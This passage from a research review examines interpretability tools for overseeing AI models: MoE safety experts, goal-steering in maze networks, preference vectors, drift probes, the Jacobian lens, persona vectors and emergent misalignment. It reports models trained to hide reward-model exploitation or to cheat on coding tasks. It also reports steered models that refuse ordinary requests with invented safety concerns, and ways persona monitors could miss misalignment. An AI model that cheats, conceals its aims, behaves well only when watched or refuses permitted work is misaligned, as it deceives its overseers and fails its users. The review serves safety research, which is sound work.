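te Lintelo and colleagues provide a direct test of this in text models. They replaced their recurrent network with a linear reader of the router logits, which still predicted safe responses with 81% accuracy in Phi-3.5-MoE and 85% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The additions derived from it hardly steered at all. Defence success was 57.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and 48.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 57.6% and 47.2% without any intervention. The recurrent network predicted somewhat better, at 92% and 95%, but its additions raised success to 80.8% and 89.2%. A modest difference in reading went with a very large difference in control.

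Predicting safe or unsafe behaviour may have been easier in this experiment than it looks. The safe examples were single harmful requests that the model refused, while the unsafe examples came from conversations of several turns, so a predictor could partly tell them apart by length. The steering results don't have this weakness, because te Lintelo and colleagues measured them on a separate collection of conversations.

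Their success also means that the poor steering results of Yang and colleagues, who tried one simple way of choosing experts in two models, may not hold generally. A better search might find experts with a larger effect, though it would have to work with images, and the results from text suggest that steering with them would reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Do safety experts exist?

Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the router treats safety as a separate task and assigns it to a small group of experts. If they are right, an overseer could watch that group or make sure it always runs. Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise even in simpler ways. According to Athmaram and colleagues, some regard experts as fine-grained specialists, while others think the apparent specialisation merely reflects how the residual stream is arranged.

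In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) looked for safety experts in Mixtral, which has 32 layers of eight experts each. Of these 256 experts, 216 were about equally active on harmful and harmless prompts, 22 were clearly more active on harmless prompts, and 18 were clearly more active on harmful ones. The study used only ten prompts of each kind, and Siddiky set the cut-offs between these groups after looking at the scores, so even the differences found in the other 40 experts may partly reflect the prompts' particular topics.

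Siddiky then suppressed five of the experts that were more active on harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. In a second experiment, with five experts chosen by a different measure, they fell from 34 to 22. The experts therefore seem to contribute to refusal. But the unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two runs, about as much as suppressing the experts reduced them, and many refusals remained.

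Mixtral may be a poor place to look for narrowly specialised experts. It sends each token to two of eight experts, so the average expert handles a quarter of all tokens and has to be useful for many purposes. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128, so its average expert handles only about 6%. Siddiky also cites a finding by Mixtral's developers that its routing follows syntax more than subject matter. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, and Fayyaz and colleagues report that its developers found some that specialise in areas such as code and scientific writing.

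The best evidence that some experts specialize in a subject comes from Do and colleagues, who studied ten MoE models. They looked for experts that the router chose often on mathematics questions, and mainly for the words that mattered most to the model's predictions. In each model, they then tripled the router's weight for the highest-ranked expert. Results on a sample of mathematics questions improved in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. They compared these results with those of the unmodified model, so we don't know whether boosting some other expert would also have helped.

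An expert that responds to a subject, however, may not distinguish safe requests from harmful ones. A question about storing household chemicals and a question about misusing them share most of their vocabulary, so a chemistry expert would be active on both. It could still be mistaken for a safety expert if a study's harmful prompts mention chemicals more often than its harmless ones. Fayyaz and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same question in both halves of a pair, but the experts they identify may instead be responding to the difference in wording between refusals and answers. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that how often a router selects an expert is a poor guide to where steering can change refusal.

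The controls in *MASCing* give stronger evidence that particular experts matter. When te Lintelo and colleagues moved the successful additions to other experts in the same layers, defence success fell to 56.3% in Phi-3.5-MoE and 45.7% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, slightly below its level without steering. The benefit therefore depended on which experts they changed, not just on disturbing the router.

The same study suggests that the group is not very small. When te Lintelo and colleagues made the search favour fewer experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B at the same strength, the defence failed in every conversation. They suggest that safe answers to harmful requests on many topics involve more experts than behaviour in a single domain does. This fits the wide spread of the signal in Yang and colleagues' detector.

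Some experts probably contribute more to refusal than others, but none of these studies found a small group that handles safety alone, and there is little reason to expect one unless developers train the router to create it. An alarm that went off whenever a supposed safety expert was idle could go off when other experts had produced a refusal without it. It could also miss a case where the model complied with a harmful request while that expert was active for an unrelated reason.

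## Can a model's current goal be read and changed from inside?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to read a network's goals. It avoided the difficulty of identifying goals by studying a small network whose goals could only be places. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes a picture of a maze as input and chooses the next move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it received a numerical reward for success, in this case for reaching a piece of cheese.

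During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A formula based on three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes part, correctly predicted its choice in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seems to have two goals, with the layout of the maze helping to determine which one it follows.

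### Moving the destination by changing one number

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the highest values appeared where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, setting it to a large positive value in one of these channels. The network then often headed for the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

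The edit also often failed. Mini and colleagues computed the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target. Averaged over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the result was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11. At 0.647 per move, the network would have about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path straight to the target, although it could still arrive after a detour. These figures come from mazes without cheese, where no real cheese could draw the network elsewhere. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. Moving the real cheese to a target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

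The edit changes a location the network uses to navigate, rather than just favouring a particular move, since reaching the same place may require going left in one maze and up in another. It doesn't settle whether the network goes to that location or to the corner. The network sometimes failed to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, and the network usually behaved as though the cheese were hidden. These edits mostly change where the network detects cheese, not whether it pursues cheese. Mini and colleagues had less control over the network's other goal, the top-right corner. Adding a vector for the corner drew the network towards it, but subtracting the vector did not make the network go there less.

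A maze is an easy case because the goal is an object in the picture and the network's layers preserve the picture's layout, so a researcher can find the goal's location by eye. There are also only two known candidates for the goal. But a goal such as gaining influence over a user has no coordinates, and nobody knows in advance what its representation should look like.

A network with several targets can instead use the same channels for all of them, at different levels of activation. Researchers later found this in a small network trained on Heist, a simple game in which an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. In a maze without locks, the network went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first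 52% of the time.

The researchers couldn't predict which number would lead to which key, and adding these numbers pushed the network into states it doesn't normally reach. Setting the activations for part of the maze to zero gives better evidence of how the network works, because zero is within their normal range. This edit reliably kept the network out of that part, whichever object was there. An overseer would not find a "red key" channel in this network and would have to learn what each level of a shared channel means.

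### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues looked for a similar map in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved to a marked square. They gave each probe the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one square. The probe then predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a map.

On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe (a small neural network) classified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. The maps showed several squares around the true goal as the goal, but the best single guess was still less than two steps from it on average, including on 15 × 15 grids.

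Arghal and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that the model encodes the map non-linearly. As with the added context term in the two-number example, a change in the activations shifts a linear probe's score for "goal" by the same amount at every square, so that change alone can't show which square the goal has moved to. A linear probe trained to predict the goal's row and column directly would be a fairer test and might do much better.

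The map also became harder to decode as the model reasoned. Once the model had written its reasoning, the non-linear probe's accuracy had fallen from about 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy on the next move had risen from 41.5% to 66.5%. A monitor for the destination would therefore do better to read it before the model settles on a move.

A decoded map can help an overseer distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. An agent that walks away from its target may simply be wrong about where the target is. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, though some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves.

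None of this shows that the decoded position guides the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues copied activations between runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying them at any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer at once changed it only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing every layer at those tokens is close to giving the model the other grid or the other answer, so this test gives little evidence about which representation matters.

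### Turning choices into a preference vector

The prompt had assigned the marked square as a goal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks a model chooses when it has a choice, which is closer to the model's own goals. They tested Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B using 6,000 tasks, including ordinary chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests.

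They showed a model two tasks at a time and asked it to complete one. From many such choices, they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, which is a number that is higher the more often the model picks that task over others. In the kind of model they fitted, the probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

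where the $\sigma$ terms allow for inconsistent choices and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal utility, the model picks each half the time. If the difference in utility equals the denominator, it picks the better one 84% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the residual stream $x$ at the end of the user's message:

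$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

The list of weights $w$ is the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics left out of the probe's training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could do well at this by recognising the kind of task, without any information about how the model ranks it. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by keeping the tasks the same and changing one sentence about the model's interests in a ten-sentence biography they gave it, for example from a fascination with talks on AI to finding them dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. In Gemma, the score for the task that matched the changed interest shifted most in 36 of 40 comparisons, so the probe's scores depend on more than the task itself.

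Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the vector to the tokens of one and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they steered against it and 99% of the time when they steered towards it. Steering also worked when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the 1% and 99% figures slightly overstate the effect.

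However, when Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's direction from every token, 98% to 99% of Gemma's usual choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices. The preference may be spread over many directions, with no single one being necessary, in which case an overseer could not block it by removing this one.

The steering result also didn't carry over to Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe read preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering at the layer where it read them best moved the model's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering never moved them by more than 17 points. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that its routing may weaken this kind of steering.

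It is also unclear what the vector makes Gemma compute. It might make the model rate a task more highly, or just mark the task as the one to pick. Gilg and colleagues concede that they can't rule out explanations based on how much a task stands out. But the vector also affects the model when it isn't choosing between two tasks, which suggests that it does more than mark one of them. Pushing in the positive direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while pushing in the negative direction made the model refuse ordinary requests and invent safety concerns to justify refusing. A developer who steered this model to be more willing could therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

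### One vector for several characters

Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six characters with very different preferences, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys suffering. They asked whether a probe trained on the default assistant would still predict the characters' preferences. If the probe had only learned what the assistant likes, it should predict a character's preferences no better than the assistant's own utilities do.

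The assistant's probe did better for all six characters. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. This prediction is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but a copy of the assistant's preferences would have given a negative correlation. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the characters' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average, and could make even the evil character choose a harmless task.

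The vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours, whether good or evil. When Gilg and colleagues steered the model in the vector's positive direction on open-ended questions, a judge's rating of the evil character's evilness rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. Researchers build persona vectors, by contrast, to represent particular traits.

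A shared representation would be a large advantage for monitoring, because an overseer could train one probe and use it to measure how any character rates a harmful act, including characters that nobody had thought to test. But harmless tasks also score high when the assistant is in charge, so the overseer would need to compare scores for harmful and harmless versions of the same task. In Gemma, the harmful versions scored 4.5 lower than the harmless ones under the assistant and 1.2 higher under the evil character. This reversal appeared only when the researchers applied the probe to a reply they had written for the model. When they applied it to the user's request, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank without reversing, so an alarm that relied on a reversal would have missed the evil character in those cases.

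Training the probe on several characters should help it generalize to new ones. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation for characters outside the training set rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four.

The evidence is worse for characters that come from training. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave as a sadist, and the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. A probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.71, so those preferences were readable, but along a different direction from the assistant's. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant's probe did transfer to a set of fine-tuned characters, including a misaligned one, for which the correlation was 0.25. The difference might come from model size, training method or the character. If training might change a model's goals, an overseer can't yet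 rely on a probe fitted beforehand.

These preferences are also a narrow kind of goal, because they concern which of two requests to answer next. We don't know whether the same vector would predict what an agent does over a long project, where it has to choose how to reach a goal and revise its approach when it learns something new.

### Does a drift probe detect a new goal or a coming failure?

Agents that work through many steps often lose track of their task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For instance, an agent that verifies answers may put so much weight on certainty that it keeps rejecting good ones until the project fails.

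*Goal-Drift Probes* describes a way to detect such problems early. It tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. A linear probe on the residual stream predicted three steps ahead whether the agent would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on runs collected separately, and 0.97 to 0.98 with a different model, Llama-3-8B. A failing agent may take more steps, so a probe could predict failure from the step number alone. To check for this, the researchers removed all the information about the step number that a linear method could find, and the AUC stayed at 0.939 or above.

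This would be a useful warning system, but the probe learned to predict failure, which can happen without a change of goal. An agent told to heat an apple might start collecting knives instead, or it might keep trying to heat the apple and never find the microwave. Both runs fail, but only the first involves a new goal. The probe's geometry suggests that it treats such cases alike. The directions for different kinds of failure had cosines of at least 0.79 with one another, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the paper interprets them as a single "about-to-fail" axis.

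A missed alarm would be the more worrying error. An agent that competently pursued a harmful goal might not look as though it was about to fail. A better test would include agents that succeed at the wrong task and check whether the probe can distinguish them from agents that succeed at the right one. The same paper reports another probe that might be more suitable. It identified which task the agent was doing with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, so an overseer could compare the decoded task with the assigned one at every step. Researchers would still need to test whether the decoded task changes when an agent takes up a different one.

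### Words that a model is ready to say

All these probes need examples of the goal or preference they are meant to detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from researchers at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which could help when an overseer doesn't know what to look for. The lens lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

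For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ alters the stream after the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens then converts an activation into scores for words:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The averaging is meant to find concepts the model could report in many contexts, rather than words that happen to fit one sentence.

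These representations can control what Claude models compute. When Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, a single swap of France for China correctly changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions of this type, swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The effect varied with the question, so the swaps pass the selection test only in the cases where they work.

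One experiment examined something closer to a plan. The model chose A or B after learning how its last choice had turned out. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", depending on which strategy the outcome called for, and swapping either word for the other reversed the model's choice.

The researchers also applied the lens to two model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The first had learned to cater to the biases of the reward models used in its training and to hide this. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for each layer, even when the user asked only for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model. The second had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked for an ordinary credit-card validator, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

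These words are a good reason to investigate a model, but they don't identify its goal. In the second model, they were already present after training on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat on its tasks, so they might reflect what it had read rather than an intention to cheat. A word also doesn't show the direction of a preference, since "reward" could appear in a model that seeks reward or in one that tries to ignore it. Swapping or removing the words and checking whether the flawed behaviour changes would be a stronger test.

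A goal could also operate without appearing in the lens. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Knowledge that a model has to report or reason with passes through these representations, while a well-practised skill can bypass them. The researchers warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might also bypass them.

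### Results on the four tests

The table applies the four tests from the start to each signal. "Not shown" means that the experiments give no good evidence either way.

| Signal | Readable on new inputs | Changing it changes behaviour | Selects a computation | Behaviour depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese location in the maze network | Yes, in new mazes | Often | Yes, for the destination | Partly; other paths remain |
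| Activation levels in the Heist network | Yes, within the game | Yes | Probably | Yes, in small tests |
| Goal position in GPT-OSS-20B | Roughly, in new grids | Not at a single layer | Not shown | Not shown |
| Preference vector | Yes, but not for Qwen's trained sadist | Yes in Gemma, barely in Qwen | Unclear | No, in Gemma |
| Drift probe | Yes, for failure | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
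| Words in the Jacobian lens | Yes, for many concepts | Yes, for facts and simple choices | Yes, where swaps work | Only for some kinds of task |

The strongest results for control involve places in a game and facts such as the name of a country, which are information a goal can use rather than goals themselves. To show that overseers can control a goal itself, researchers would need a language model that competently pursues an aim its prompt did not set. They would then have to replace that aim from inside the model and find that its choices change to suit the new aim across several unrelated tasks.

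## Do personas and misaligned characters have internal switches?

A persona is a mode with many preferences, so an internal switch between personas could change a model's choices across many tasks. The main reason to think such switches exist is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

### From insecure code to a bad character

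Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by chance in 2025, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) recount in *Where is the Mind?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither secure code nor insecure code written for a stated educational purpose had the same effect. The security holes alone therefore can't explain the change, and what the code suggests about its author seems to matter too.

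The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Beckmann and Butlin put the figure at 50% of the evaluation questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same kind of behaviour without code, by training on bad advice in eight subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also produced the behaviour in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about what a bad character is like, so they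 suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that developers can sometimes avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early, because models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned.

### Two ways to find a persona

Chen and colleagues (2025) begin with a trait they can name, such as evil. They write one system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that encourages the trait and another that discourages it, and collect the model's responses under each. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, write it for layer $\ell$ as

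$$v_\ell = \bar a_\ell(Y^+) - \bar a_\ell(Y^-)$$

where $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ are the two sets of responses. To monitor the trait, an overseer measures how far a new activation $a$ extends along the vector:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (2, 0), and a new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. The activation's second number doesn't affect the score.

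Chen and colleagues built vectors for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two small open models. Beckmann and Butlin report that adding such a vector brought out the bad behaviour and subtracting the vector suppressed it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that the same vectors respond to system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data. One probe could therefore, in principle, detect a change of character from any of these causes.

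Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features linked to misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Their dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. They measured how active each feature was on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, and steered the original model with each of them. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

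The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, but this only loosely checks capability, since a coherent answer can still be wrong.

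The feature also worked well as a monitor. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, so an overseer watching the feature would have been warned before the behaviour showed up in tests. They point out that this was an easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

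In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. They then took models trained on good advice and steered them with one feature at a time. The most effective feature made 62% of answers misaligned in Gemma 3 27B, 35% in Gemma 2 9B, 25% in Llama 3.1 8B and 16% in Qwen 2.5 7B, again with at most 10% incoherent. Random features from the same pool almost never had this effect.

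Steering could also undo the misalignment. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding a feature associated with claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. But the features that best caused misalignment weren't always good at removing it, and the strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across subjects. The rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning also didn't predict how well the feature would steer the model. An overseer might therefore need to monitor one feature and intervene on another.

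### Are persona vectors gateways?

Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that alter a model's behaviour in most or all contexts. They reason that training on examples of insecure code is too narrow to plausibly teach a model what an evil character would say about medicine, politics or dinner guests. The model must therefore already be able to compute those answers, and fine-tuning only has to make them accessible. In the routing equation, the persona vector would set many of the gates at once.

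Fine-tuning could do this simply. Some common methods can, in effect, add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a persona vector, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering.

The layers at which steering works fit this account. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which persona vectors worked in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late layers. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, all the features that caused misalignment were also in middle layers. As with function vectors, this pattern suggests that these vectors and features do more than push the model towards certain words.

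There is also some evidence that the change affects more than tone. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on LessWrong, describes how models responded when users challenged their false claims. A model playing a role backed down from its claim about the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. An emergently misaligned model that had defended Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities repeated its claim, and such models stuck to their claims about half the time.

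These results make it plausible that persona vectors select computations, but they don't pass the selection test as clearly as the register edits of Shih and colleagues. In that experiment, the task's rules determined the right answer after each edit. Nobody can say exactly how an evil character should answer every question, and a vector that merely favoured menacing language might produce sinister replies on many subjects. A stricter test would adapt the label swap that Shih and colleagues used on function vectors, by labelling a harmful option and a harmless one and then swapping the labels. If steering towards evil selects a character, the model's choice should follow the harmful option to its new label.

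The claim that a single direction is enough looks weaker. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. No single feature matched the pattern of bad behaviour in any of their fine-tuned models. On one prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced a fantasy of being worshipped by the whole world, rules about how each gender should behave, and a call to mass action.

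Correcting one trait can also leave much of the character in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46% to 79%, above the 56% it scored before that training. However, 24% of its answers to the misalignment questions were still misaligned. The model probably has several switches with broad and overlapping effects.

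### Does fine-tuning recruit a persona that is already there?

The gateway argument holds only if the persona exists before the bad training. Nadaf tested this in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same written answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the activations over those words came from the prompt's description of the speaker.

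Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code, and got a four-dimensional subspace for each. The subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The part they shared lay mostly (82%) outside a subspace for writing style. Nadaf then fixed the persona subspace before training any misaligned model and tested what happened when it was missing or artificially active.

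| What Nadaf did | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removed a random subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Added the persona subspace, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |
| Added a random vector, with no fine-tuning | none |
| Fine-tuned normally, then removed the persona subspace during answers | about a third fewer than without removal |

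This is good evidence that the model already contained something that can produce broad misalignment and that this kind of fine-tuning relies on it. Removing the subspace during training stopped the misalignment from forming, but removing it afterwards left most of the misalignment in place. Under the test of dependence, an overseer therefore could not count on this subspace to block a persona that had already formed.

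Permanent edits to the weights did no better. Nadaf edited the finished weights so they would no longer write into the subspace, but the tendency to misbehave returned at the same injected dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona signal again lay inside the subspace.

Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which was giving reckless advice. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure removed misalignment or the model's whole capacity to represent a bad character. A model without that capacity might be worse at writing fiction or recognising a fraud.

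The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that the model infers a bad author from bad data. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which reverses the original result. The expected difference appeared only in a measurement of the first training step, where insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the educational version did. These results all come from one model that had already been through instruction training, so Nadaf can't tell whether the subspace came from pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) or from later training.

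Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of their features. The documents that activated the features most were often about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from them did, at rates up to 10%. Questions and answers generated in the same way from random documents had a smaller effect. One interpretation they offer is that the chat-style data attaches an existing persona to the role of the assistant rather than creating a new one.

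### Is character the only cause?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call the general version of this idea the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model to give an answer makes the Assistant more like someone who would give it. Someone who puts security holes in code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, while someone who does so for a security course is being helpful. This difference accounts for the results of the original controls.

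Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the explanation is. One alternative they consider is a "router" view, in which training creates a simple mechanism that chooses between personas to pursue an aim that none of them has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different characters until one held the user's attention. An overseer who read only the persona vectors would see a series of harmless characters and miss the aim behind the changes.

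An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide which task to set. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities across variants of this test. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that a persona probe is relevant only to the Assistant's own replies.

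*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises a rival explanation of emergent misalignment based on superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. If a feature for insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one for cruelty, adding 10 units of the first would also add 3 units along the second. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about an author.

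Nadaf's removal experiment may not distinguish between these explanations. If the overlapping features lie in the persona subspace, removing that subspace would prevent the broad misalignment whether the model had inferred a bad author or the directions had merely interfered. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) discusses other influences, including the course of training and what the model represents before training begins. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that researchers can't yet compare the explanations fairly because the evidence for each comes from different code, data and models.

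A persona is also only a mode, so identifying it may not reveal the goal behind it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* contrasts a model that is helpful because it puts users first with one that complies only when there are signs it is being monitored. Both could score high on a probe for helpfulness.

### When a persona monitor might fail

Persona probes look best when researchers test them on prompts that openly ask for a trait. For example, *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that persona scores rose with the trait level, from 1 to 5, written into a system prompt, although the relationship was weak for hallucination. This shows that the scores reflect instructions, but not that they predict which of two similar prompts will lead to a bad answer.

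Chen and colleagues found that their monitoring correlations shrank when they compared only prompts of the same type. To see why this can happen, suppose five prompts call for evil behaviour, score 10 on the probe and get evil answers. Another ninety-five neutral prompts score 0, but one of them also gets an evil answer. The correlation across all 100 prompts is about 0.9, yet the probe misses the only evil answer that an overseer couldn't have predicted by reading the prompt.

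A second problem is that a model may represent the same trait differently under another persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors after prompting models to adopt various personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the active persona, and these differences were associated with differences in steering and probe accuracy. Most trait vectors come from the default assistant, so they may work worst after a model has left that persona, when an overseer would most need a reliable reading.

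There are partial replies to this objection. The honesty vector that helped the misaligned Llama model came from the aligned version, so its direction remained useful after the change of character. The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues also transferred to several prompted characters, but not to the sadist they had trained into Qwen. And *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a vector taken from a related fine-tuned version of a model gives access to some traits that the standard method can't extract from the model itself. An overseer could extract vectors from several characters in advance, but all of them might still miss an unfamiliar character.

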